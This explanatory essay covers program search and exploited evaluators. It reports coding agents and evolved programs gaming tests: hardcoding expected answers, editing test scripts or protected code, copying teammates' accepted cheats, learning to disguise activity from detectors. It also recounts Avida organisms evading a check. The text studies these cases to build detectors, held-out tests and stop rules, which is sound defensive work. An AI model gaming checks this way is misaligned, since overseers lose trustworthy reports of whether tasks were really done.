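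Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every choice right by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward, without looking at the object. The experimenters fixed this by presenting the objects in random order.

A held-out test generated by the same program would have missed the fault, because food and poison would have alternated there too. New test cases help only if they break the pattern. The experimenter can also remove the information that the task requires and score the best candidate again. If a network still recognises poison without sensory input, it must be using something else, such as the order in which food and poison appear.

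### Patches that pass their tests

Program repair offers some of the clearest evidence on the difference between passing tests and doing the task. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) audited the published patches of GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. GenProg is the system that had "repaired" a sorting program by returning empty lists. The title of a 2012 GenProg paper that Qi and colleagues cite claims fixes for 55 of 105 bugs.

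The audit calls a patch *plausible* if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the tests used to accept it. Most of the published patches were not even plausible, and had been accepted because of errors in the evaluation code. The overwhelming majority were incorrect. The researchers then built Kali, a system with a simpler search space. It produced at least as many correct patches as each of the other three systems, so their more complex search spaces had brought little benefit.

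The technical report on the same study, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (2015), also covers ClearView, which patches running programs so they survive attacks. ClearView patched nine of ten security vulnerabilities, and at least four of those patches were correct. A patch can stop a particular attack without making the program behave correctly.

Running the original tests properly would have exposed the implausible patches, but finding patches that pass those tests and fail elsewhere requires a second set. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), used this method on small programs that students had written for a programming course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, one from the instructor and one from a tool that generates tests to exercise every branch of a correct solution. The researchers used one set to guide the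 repair and the other to evaluate the result.

Smith and colleagues found that when a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break passing tests as to fix failing ones. Novice programmers also overfitted to the tests, and the tools did no worse. A program search often spends most of its time in this situation, making small changes to something that nearly works. A held-out check matters more at that stage than at the start, when almost any gain was probably real.

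### Lion and selection on larger tasks

Researchers sometimes test candidate algorithms on easier tasks because the real task takes too long. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved a new *optimizer*, the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. The training runs they cared about could take days on 512 chips, so the search used small tasks that took at most 20 minutes on one chip. The workload of these tasks could be more than 10,000 times smaller.

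Each search began with AdamW, the standard optimizer, and produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs in about three days. It ran only about a tenth of them, because the rest repeated earlier programs' calculations. Chen and colleagues then tested promising programs on a task about 500 times larger than the search tasks. The score used in the search could keep rising while the score on the larger task fell, which they call *meta-overfitting*.

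In one run, overfitting began after about 15% of the search, and in another after about 90%. About half of 50 runs began to overfit early, and those that began overfitting later tended to find programs that worked better on the larger task. Experimenters can't tell from the visible score when overfitting begins, because the score rises both before and after. An experimenter who checks only the final program may therefore miss a better one from earlier in the run.

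Chen and colleagues selected programs in stages:

1. The search collects programs that score well on the small tasks.
2. Each promising program trains a larger model for longer, on a task ten times the size.
3. Only programs that beat the baseline there go on to a task 100 times the size.
4. The researchers simplify the programs that remain.

The researchers removed the statements that had no effect on the output, which made up about 70% of the evolved programs. They also deleted statements that affected the output but made little difference to the results, such as one that took the arcsine of the gradient, because they expected shorter programs to generalise better. The final optimizer, Lion, changes every weight by the same amount in each step, apart from a standard correction that keeps weights small. The current gradient and a running average of past gradients determine the direction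 of each change. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running value per weight instead of two.

Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points, but on some large language and image-text datasets, Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from AdamW. Later comparisons are also mixed. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which AdamW slightly outperformed Lion on a 355-million-parameter language model, and suggests that inventors may be better at tuning their own optimizers. In *PowerStep* (2026), Lion came close to AdamW on two language models at its recommended lower learning rate, but became unstable at rates that AdamW could handle. Selection on larger tasks produced an optimizer that works at full scale, though its advantage varies from task to task.

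### AIDE² and its two scores

AIDE² uses held-out scoring as part of its search. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE² as a system from the company Weco AI that evolves the code of an AI research agent. In the inner loop, an agent improves a program for a given task, guided by a public score. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code, and a private, held-out score determines whether to keep the rewrite.

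To grade an agent *a*, the system runs it on *T* tasks with a fixed budget for each. The agent works on task *t* using only the public score and then hands in one solution, *x̂*ₜ. The system scores this solution on private data and averages over the tasks:

*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ *r*ₜᵖʳⁱᵛ(*x̂*ₜ).

The system runs each task several times and averages the results. A rewrite replaces the current best agent only if its grade *g* is higher. Raising the public score doesn't improve an agent's grade unless its solutions also do well on the private data. The fixed budget prevents agents from getting higher grades by spending more. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a search on that score might have accepted them.

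The main run lasted eight days without human intervention and produced 100 agents, including the starting one. It accepted seven rewrites, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers developed over two years scored 0.749. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Some of the rise in the grade may be luck. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. If the noise in a grade had a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 100 equally good agents would appear about 0.025 better than it was, a third of the reported gain. If the standard deviation were 0.03, luck could account for the whole gain. Srikanth and colleagues also warn that one lucky rewrite can mislead the rest of the run, because later rewrites build on it.

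Tests on four benchmarks that played no part in the selection give stronger evidence. The table shows average results with standard errors, and higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent, from step 85 | Weco's hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | programming contests on hard planning problems | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
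| MLE-Bench | machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 | improving a weather model | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench | machine-learning research problems | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, by more than twice the standard error of the difference. Its lead over the hand-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench the difference could easily be chance, and WeatherBench 2 contributed one task, with three runs per agent. Only the weather modelling task was of a different type from those used for selection.

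Srikanth and colleagues also measured exploits, which the grade did not cover. Each agent wrote GPU kernels to run as fast as possible in isolation, and the researchers then used those kernels to train real models. They counted a kernel as an exploit if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that gain in training, or crashed. The exploit rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at the end. The hand-built agent's rate was 39%.

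The drop is from 21 of the 38 kernel-model pairs tested to 12, and the final agent leads the hand-built one by only three pairs. The definition also includes legitimate kernels that work badly inside a larger program. The result is encouraging but doesn't show which rewrite was responsible.

The final agent's code contains some safeguards of its own. One is an instruction in every code-writing prompt to prefer solutions that will generalise to private data. Another lowers the scores of candidates that stand out from the other top ones, to avoid choosing a lucky result, but it never affected the agent's choice because it leaves the candidates in the same order. A third repairs a scoring script that had failed completely whenever a single test case failed. The repair was sensible, but it means that an agent's code could affect the script that graded it.

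All five researchers work at Weco AI, which also uses the hand-built agent in production. The agents they tested on the outside benchmarks all came from the one main run. Independent repetitions would show how much of that run's result was due to luck.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Two searches with identical settings can end with very different programs, so a comparison of search methods based on one run each may rank them incorrectly. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, an IBM Research study published in September 2026, Oved, Pony and colleagues tested three methods on five tasks. They ran each method 40 times on every task, with 200 turns per run, and calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of runs.

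The ranking of methods depended on the number of runs. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX came last with one run and first with the best of 40. More runs always raise the expected best score, as the optimizer's curse implies, but they help some methods more than others. Oved and colleagues recommend reporting results for many combinations of run length and number of runs. They also found that long runs could waste computing. On one task, a method did best with about 40 turns per run, and further turns added nothing.

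More runs also give the search more chances to find an exploit. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions, in three groups of 100, so that they finish quickly. The highest-scoring program got 21,277 by scheduling only one transaction from each group, which worked because the evaluator didn't check for missing transactions. The best program that scheduled all 300 scored 4,386. Two of the method's 40 runs found this exploit. A single run would have had a 5% chance of finding it, and ten runs would have had a 44% chance.

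In October, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared the same methods with independent sampling, in which a language model writes each program from scratch. One evolutionary step used about six times as many tokens (fragments of text) as one independent sample, because its prompt included earlier programs. With equal token budgets and the exploits removed, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it led by 23% to 28%. On transaction scheduling, the largest lead fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02 once schedules had to include every transaction.

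These figures may understate evolution's advantage, because its scores were still rising at the largest budget in the comparison. They still suggest a useful control for any search, which is to use the same number of tokens on independent samples, apply the same checks to both sets of programs, and see how much of the gain remains.

### Cheap evaluators that evolve

Held-out tests and repeated runs are practical only if scoring is quick. When one evaluation needs hours of simulation or a laboratory experiment, engineers often train a faster model to predict the result, but the search can exploit the predicted score too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Janus* with a fluorescent protein. They trained a predictor on variants close to the natural protein and let a search optimise its predictions. As the search moved further from the natural protein, the predicted score rose to about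 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

The Janus system evolves its fast evaluators alongside the candidates. A language model uses its subject knowledge to write the evaluators as short programs, and Janus fits their adjustable numbers to the real results so far. It selects for evaluators that rank the best candidates at the top, even if their predictions are less accurate on average. After each real result, it adjusts the weights of the evaluators that had recommended the candidate.

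Janus uses the evolved evaluators only to choose which candidates get a real evaluation next. A candidate must pass a real evaluation before it can become a parent or the reported winner. Janus also sends some candidates to the real evaluator without ranking them, in case the evolved evaluators all score the same kind of design wrongly.

Liu and colleagues tested Janus on five design problems, including battery charging and the control of a chemical reactor, with three runs per method. They compared it with a search that used only real evaluations. On average, Janus needed 59.1% fewer real evaluations than that search to reach 99% of the search's final improvement. The reduction ranged from 17% for an optical device (40 evaluations instead of 48) to 83% for a delivery problem (5 instead of 29).

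The design protects the search from errors in the low-compute evaluators, but not from errors in the real one. If the real evaluator has a flaw, the low-compute ones can learn to predict which candidates exploit it, and the search may find the exploit sooner. The experimenter should therefore keep some tests that none of the evaluators use.

### When a held-out test wears out

A held-out test gradually loses its value as people or programs use its results to make choices. If a program is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest score among 10 such programs will overstate their true accuracy by about 2 points on average, and the highest among 100 by about 3. These figures assume that the programs make independent mistakes. Closely related programs make many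 of the same mistakes, which reduces the overstatement.

The damage is much greater if the search receives the held-out score after every attempt, because it can combine information from all the scores. Suppose 100 programs answer the 1,000 questions at random. Using only the overall scores, without access to the correct answers, a search can reverse the answers of every program that scored below 50% and let all 100 vote on each question. The vote gets about 60% of the test right, or about 79% with 1,000 random programs. On new questions, both would get 50%.

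The outer loop in AIDE² can overfit to the private grade. The grade is held out from the inner loop, but the agent in the outer loop reads earlier agents' grades before it proposes the next rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues therefore rely on the outside benchmarks, rather than the rising grade, as evidence that the gains generalise.

An experimenter can slow overfitting to the tests by returning only "accept" or "reject" instead of a score, and by requiring a clear margin. If a rewrite must beat the current program by two standard errors, about 2 in 100 equally good rewrites will pass by luck. If it must win by three, about 1 in 700 will. The stricter margin also rejects more small but real improvements, unless the experimenter runs more repetitions.

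After choosing the winner, the experimenter should compare it with the starting program on a test that hasn't been used before, with fresh runs of both. Each program needs about eight runs to detect a true difference of one σ at two standard errors. If the experimenter changes the search because the result is disappointing, that test has become part of the selection, and the next search needs a new one.

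A program that generates random test cases can supply a new test whenever the old one has been used too often to be reliable. But all its tests will share the same patterns, such as food alternating with poison, so at least the final test should come from a different source.

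## Detecting exploits while the search is running

A final test may reveal that the winning program is an exploit, but by then the search may have spent days refining it. Checks during the run can remove an exploit before other programs descend from it. There is little time to do this, because an exploit can replace every valid program in the population within about a hundred candidates.

### How one exploit takes over

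Vesper's published settings make it possible to estimate the speed of a takeover. Ishibashi and colleagues used five islands with at most five programs each. The parent of a new candidate comes from the top 20% with probability 0.7 and otherwise from the rest. After every 50 candidates, Vesper copies the top 10% of each island to the neighbouring islands in a ring.

The top 20% of five programs is a single program, so an exploit that outscores everything else on its island is the parent of 70% of that island's new candidates. The following estimate of the consequences assumes that all islands receive equal numbers of candidates, that a full island drops its lowest-scoring program, and that every child of an exploit inherits the exploit and outscores every valid program.

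1. With one exploit on the island, the next candidate descends from it with probability 0.7. With two exploits, the probability that the parent is one of them is 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.775. With three it is 0.85, and with four 0.925.
2. The island therefore needs on average 1/0.7 + 1/0.775 + 1/0.85 + 1/0.925 ≈ 5 new candidates before all five of its programs are exploits. That is about 25 candidates for the run as a whole.
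3. The top 10% of five programs is half a program, which presumably rounds up to one. If migration goes in both directions, the exploit reaches two more islands at most 50 candidates after it appears, and the last two islands 50 candidates later.
4. The last islands fill up after about 25 more candidates.

No valid program is left to serve as a parent roughly 125 candidates after the first exploit. If only half the children inherit the exploit, that number rises only to about 150, because most of the delay comes from waiting for migrations. Vesper runs without checks averaged 452 candidates in one of the main settings, so an exploit that appeared in the first half of a run would have had ample time to displace every valid parent.

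The exploit can also spread without being a parent. In the same experiments, the open-source system OpenEvolve gave its language model the three highest-scoring programs and two others chosen for variety. An exploit with a record score would be among the top three, so the model would receive it as an example of good work.

In a run of 1,500 turns with 12 islands, Poudel and colleagues observed a program that kept the whole cache displace one that compressed it. The valid, compressing program led at turn 1,073, but by turn 1,264 the exploit, which came from a different lineage, had replaced it. The search didn't retain the valid program. The mutation behind the exploit was in code that comments marked as off limits. OpenEvolve's standard prompt doesn't mention those markers, and the software applied edits outside them. The researchers estimate that about ten lines of code would make it reject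 such edits.

### The Vesper experiment

Vesper uses a second agent to inspect each candidate's code after the evaluator has scored it. If the agent decides that a program exploits the scoring instead of solving the problem, that program can't become a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the standard problem of placing 26 non-overlapping circles in a square of side 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result is 2.634.

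They tested two OpenAI models, the stronger gpt-5.2-codex and the weaker gpt-5.1-codex-mini, with and without detection, and with and without letting agents search a database of earlier attempts. Each combination had two runs, each with a budget of 40 million tokens. The weaker model did all the detecting. Candidate counts and flagged shares in the table are averages, and the last column gives the best valid score from either run.

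| Model | Database | Detection | Candidates | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | no | off | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | no | on | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | yes | off | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | yes | on | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| Weaker | no | off | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| Weaker | no | on | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| Weaker | yes | off | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
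| Weaker | yes | on | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |

Without detection, the stronger model's highest raw scores were above 10¹⁰. Ishibashi and colleagues excluded every score above 3 before they reported the best result. This cap can't exclude a valid packing. The circles can't cover more than the area of the square, so the sum of π*r*² is at most 1. For a fixed total area, the sum of 26 radii is largest when they are all equal, which gives at most √(26/π) ≈ 2.88. If the evaluator had applied this cap during the run, it would have rejected the most extreme exploits with almost no extra computation, but it would have missed an exploit that scored 2.65.

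According to the paper's text, detection improved the stronger model's results, but the table shows no gain. With detection, the best valid score was the same without the database and slightly lower with it. One likely reason is that the problem was too easy for exploits to do much harm. The stronger model matched AlphaEvolve's result after about 3.9 million tokens, a tenth of the budget, so it may have found its best packings before any exploit spread. A coding agent given an exploit as its parent may also write a valid program instead, contrary to the assumption in the estimate above.

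Detection used part of the budget. With detection on, the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates, and the weaker model 3% to 8% fewer. The weaker model also reached lower scores with detection, although the agent flagged nothing. Its loss of candidates is too small to explain much of the difference, which could be chance, since each setting had only two runs. Counting tokens overstates the expense, because a token from the weaker model costs about a ninth as much as one from the stronger model.

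The flagged shares are based on the agent's own judgments, and Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often it was wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a capable model will produce exploits in an ordinary search, but weak evidence that this check leads to better programs.

### What a detector can do alone

Suppose a run has *N* candidates, a share *p* of them are exploits, and the detector catches each exploit with probability *c*. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one exploit gets through is

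1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ᴺ.

A run of 452 candidates in which 8% are exploits contains about 36 exploits. A detector that catches 90% of them misses 3.6 on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is about 97%.

| Share caught | Exploits that get through | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.2 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 97% |
| 99% | 0.36 | 30% |
| 99.9% | 0.036 | 4% |

To keep the chance of an undetected exploit in a run below 5%, the detector has to catch about 99.9% of exploits. Three separate detectors that each catch 90% would achieve this if their mistakes were independent, but language models tend to miss the same exploits. A detector that misses an exploit in one candidate will also probably miss it in that candidate's children. Compared with independent mistakes, these correlated misses make it less likely that a run has any undetected exploit, but they make the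 damage worse when one occurs.

False alarms also matter because they remove valid candidates. The same run has about 416 valid candidates, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them removes about four, and one that wrongly flags 5% removes about 21. A breakthrough may be among those removed, because a program that works in an unfamiliar way can look suspicious.

A detector can therefore reduce the number of exploits and delay a takeover, but it can't guarantee that the surviving programs are valid. The experimenter also needs hard limits in the evaluator, such as the cap for circle packing, and a way to undo the damage from exploits found later.

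### Held-out tests, file checks and model judges

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) evaluated three ways of detecting exploits. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the tests and the script that ran them, so it could easily copy the answers or edit the script. To detect exploits, the researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, checked whether the test files had changed, and asked language models to judge the final programs. They then reviewed every case that looked suspicious by hand.

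Three commercial agents wrote 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Seven were exploits, and three were partial solutions, such as programs that solved small inputs and guessed the rest. The other four were legitimate programs that were too slow or mishandled an unusual case. Three other partial solutions, all by Claude Code, passed even the held-out tests because the tests for that problem covered too few kinds of input.

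The check for changed files raised six alarms on problems whose tests were sound, all for Gemini CLI. In five cases the agent had deleted the test files after finishing, and in the sixth it had edited the script although its program was correct. None of these changes increased a score. The check also can't detect a program that contains the expected answers, which was the most common exploit.

The model judges received the problem and the program but not the tests. The table shows the mistakes several judges made on 308 submissions from the other two agents. Of these submissions, 12 were exploits according to the human review.

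| Judge | Exploits missed (of 12) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 3 |

Both of GPT-5's misses were on problems with a wrong test, where a program that matched the faulty answer looked like an honest mistake. With only 12 exploits in the sample, two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%. The review also assumed that unflagged programs were honest. Gabor and colleagues cite figures from METR, the evaluation organisation, for longer and more complex tasks, where its detector also missed about 17% of exploits but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest attempts, compared with 1% here.

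At these rates, a run with 36 exploits would let about six through. It would also lose about four valid candidates at the lower false-alarm rate and 19 at the higher one.

GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software libraries, uses a detector to look for exploits in programs that have already passed its tests. GPT-5 receives the tests, the model's changes, a human expert's changes and a written standard for what counts as cheating. It gives several independent verdicts, and the majority decides. The detector classified about 30% of attempts by recent models as exploits, and 18% of attempts were exploits that also passed the correctness tests. Among programs that reached 95% of the expert's speed-up, 1% to 5% were exploits.

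One of these programs had to determine whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, but it checked only the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes that check, so the program returned row 3 instead of row 7. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, which almost never reveal the fault, though it is obvious to anyone who reads the code.

The GSO team checked hundreds of flagged programs by hand while tuning the detector, but gave no rate for missed exploits. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five verdicts is right 94% of the time. But a model that misunderstands a program once is likely to misunderstand it again, so voting helps less with those mistakes.

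Each method can catch exploits that others miss. A user of AlphaEvolve told Bäuerle and colleagues that the system had defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Such a trick may also work on held-out inputs, but a judge that reads the code could notice it. Checking for changed files produced nothing useful in Gabor and colleagues' experiment, but it would have stopped the takeover that Poudel and colleagues observed, which depended on an edit to protected code. In a program search, the protected code is known exactly, so this check adds almost no overhead and rarely raises a false alarm.

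A judge should get the code and the task, but probably not the candidate's score. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges that accepted or rejected programs before delivery. Most let more exploits through when told that the program had passed the automatic tests. Every judge reduced the number of exploits delivered, but the strictest ones also rejected some genuine solutions.

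### Discarding or penalising flagged candidates

The search can discard a flagged candidate, as Vesper does, or give it a lower score. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared these two responses in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a small language model on programming problems that it could pass without solving them, by overwriting the function that ran the tests, and repeated each experiment ten times.

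Neither penalising nor discarding flagged answers worked best in every case. Small or infrequent penalties didn't prevent the exploit. Larger ones suppressed it more often, but also increased the incentive for the model to learn to deceive the detector. With the largest penalty, which rose with the detector's suspicion score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of the runs. When the detector was a probe, discarding flagged answers stopped the model from learning to disguise its internal activations, though the model still found exploits that the probe had never been able to recognise. When the detector was a language model, discarding flagged answers had no advantage over penalising them.

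Penalties are less suitable for an evolutionary search because selection depends on the highest scores rather than the average. Wong and colleagues calculate that an exploit earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25 when the detector is right 90% of the time. A model that learns from average reward will tend towards honest attempts. An evolutionary search would keep the one exploit in ten that escaped the penalty, at its full score. Subtracting a fixed amount would also barely change a score of 10¹⁰.

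Excluding flagged candidates from the parents altogether is therefore safer. Replacing the score with a fixed low value, as *Frontis-MA1* did with −0.5, has nearly the same effect if every valid program scores higher. In both cases the experimenter should keep the flagged programs in a separate store, so that people can examine them and restore any that the detector flagged by mistake. The language model that writes the mutations should have no access to that store, because it may copy an exploit even if the exploit is labelled as a failure.

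### Agents that copy an accepted exploit

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a Harvard Business School preprint, gives evidence that agents copy their teammates' cheats. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six main models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. In the abstract's most striking result, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work.

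Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed that test. Agents had instructions not to change the tests or write special cases for them, and to write "ABORT" and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if its program passed the faulty test. In most experiments, agents could also open a file of teammates' programs, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

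The 94% and 4% appear to come from teams whose record contained their own members' live work. Which agents saw a cheat therefore depended on what their teammates had done, and perhaps on how easy the problem was to cheat on. Other experiments avoid this by planting the record. One planted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the same main model, from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model. The effect is large in all three, but the main model's baseline was much higher than 4%.

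That baseline depended largely on one sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents that saw no other work, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included the sentence, and 4 of 68 cheated when they didn't. Prompts in a program search usually contain a similar message, because they show earlier programs with their scores and ask for a higher score.

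Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. A language model reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the record labelled as accepted.

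Vaid also linked 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. After one planted agent cheated, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated too, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly linked networks and 26% in networks where neighbours were also linked to each other, but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference is real. The networks with linked neighbours are more like a ring of islands. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

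The problems had no honest solution that passed all the tests, which makes copying more attractive than in most searches. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But in one setting of Hu and colleagues' experiments, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied the most, in 85% of its programs after seeing ten examples, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never copied. An experimenter therefore can't rely on a developer's reputation to choose a model that won't copy.

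Hu and colleagues also worked out when an exploit spreads through a chain of agents that learn from one another's programs. Suppose each agent sees *k* programs that passed the evaluator, chosen at random, and a small share *x* of them are exploits. The chance that an agent sees one is about *kx*. If it then copies the exploit with probability θ, it produces a passing exploit with probability *kx*θ. It produces an ordinary passing program with probability *u*. The share of exploits among the next agent's examples is therefore about

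*kx*θ/*u* = *Rx*, where *R* = *k*θ/*u*.

The exploit spreads if *R* is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less. With five examples and a success rate of 50%, the threshold for θ is 10%. On a harder problem with a success rate of 10%, the threshold is only 2%, because there are fewer valid programs to dilute the exploits. A program search takes its examples mostly from the top scores rather than at random, so an exploit should spread more easily than the formula suggests. Showing fewer examples lowers *R*, but removing exploits from the examples is more direct. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops the copying.

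### What to log

The experimenter can undo a takeover only if the log shows where the exploit went. Removing the exploit itself isn't enough, since its descendants may contain the same trick, and so may programs whose author merely saw it in a prompt. For each candidate, the log should therefore include:

- the parent, the island, the exact change to the code, and every other program shown in the prompt
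- the score on each test, the output itself, and the version of the evaluator
- running time, memory use, errors, and the times at which the sandbox started and stopped
- every file the candidate or its author read or wrote, and every call to the evaluator
- the detector's verdict and its reasons

*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, gives its model judges much of this material: the record of files read and written, the calls to the evaluator, the final program, and scores recomputed by the researchers. A judge can then notice, for instance, that an agent read the test answers before writing a program that looks legitimate. The judges concluded that 57% of runs by seven agents contained an exploit.

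The log must be outside the sandbox, where candidates can't change it. Saving the whole population at every migration is also worthwhile. In Vesper that means 25 programs after every 50 candidates, which takes hardly any storage. If an exploit is found at candidate 300 and traced in the log to candidate 230, the search can restart from the copy saved at candidate 200.

### Which events should stop a run

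Nobody is there to judge alarms in an unattended run, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand how the system should respond to each one. Stopping for every suspicious score would waste much of the run. A milder response is to *freeze* a lineage. Its programs stay in the log but can't serve as parents or examples, while the rest of the search continues.

| Event | Likely cause | Automatic response |
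|---|---|---|
| A score beyond a proven limit | fault in the evaluator | stop the run |
| A reference program's score changes | changed evaluator, missing files or a faulty machine | stop, and return to the last good copy |
| A change to the evaluator or its target files | a failure of the sandbox | stop the run |
| A blocked network connection or an attempt to read a password | a program acting outside its task | stop the run and alert a person |
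| The detector crashes or gives no verdict | overload, or a candidate that breaks it | accept no new parents until it works |
| An unusually high share of flagged candidates | an exploit that is spreading | pause, and check the lineages involved |
| A new best score exactly equal to a known ceiling | a program that avoids the task | freeze the lineage |
| The visible score rises and the held-out score falls | overfitting or an exploit | freeze the lineage |

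*Reference programs* are programs whose correct scores the experimenter already knows, such as the starting program and a simple cheat that should fail. Scoring these two again after every 50 candidates adds about 4% to the compute used for evaluation. This check would soon have exposed the deleted target files in the GenProg experiment, because the reference cheat would have received a perfect score.

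An alarm that goes off when a score reaches a known ceiling would have caught the exploit that Poudel and colleagues reported, because a program that really discards most of the cache is unlikely to score as well as one that keeps the full cache.

The experimenter can measure the usual share of flagged candidates in trial runs and use it to set an alarm threshold. If the detector normally flags 8% of candidates, it flags an average of four in a block of 50, and ten or more only 0.6% of the time. A run of 450 candidates has nine such blocks, so a threshold of ten would cause a false alarm in about 5% of runs. The true figure is higher because related candidates tend to get the same result.

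A large jump in a candidate's score is a good reason to run slower checks on it before it becomes a parent, such as asking the model to criticise its own program. The jump alone doesn't justify stopping the whole run, because a real discovery causes one too. Some exploits will still pass every check, especially if the search has had many chances to find what the checks miss.

The failed automatic shutdown at OpenAI showed that alarms need testing too. Before a long run, the experimenter can insert a known cheat into a short test run and confirm that the detector flags it, that the search never uses it as a parent or example, and that its log entry is complete. In a second test, the experimenter can give a reference program a deliberately wrong expected score, which should stop the run.

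## When the search adapts to the checks placed on it

A check that works in a trial run may stop working later, because only programs that don't trigger it leave descendants. Charles Ofria had this problem in an experiment with Avida, a system in which self-copying programs compete for space and processor time.

### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria wanted to know how these digital organisms evolve to cope with a high mutation rate. The organisms can become robust, so that fewer mutations harm them. They can also perform tasks, such as simple logical operations on input numbers. Avida rewards these tasks with faster execution, which lets the organisms replicate faster. To study robustness by itself, Ofria tried to block every mutation that raised the replication rate.

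After every mutation, the system paused and ran the mutant in an isolated test environment to measure how quickly it copied itself. The system removed mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents and kept the rest.

Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating. An organism that didn't replicate in the test wasn't measured as faster than its parent, so it passed. Its descendants could then evolve to replicate faster in the normal environment, as long as they still stopped in the test.

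Blind mutation was enough to produce this. Any mutant that showed extra speed in the test disappeared, so faster mutants could spread only if their extra speed didn't appear in the test.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution used in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now used randomness to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could then replicate faster.

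### What repeated tests achieve

One apparent remedy is to test each mutant several times. Suppose an organism performs the task with probability *p* each time it runs, and the test always detects it. The organism then passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and all *k* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Number of tests | Passes if *p* = 0.5 | Passes if *p* = 0.1 | Passes if *p* = 0.01 |
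|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| 30 | almost never | 4% | 74% |
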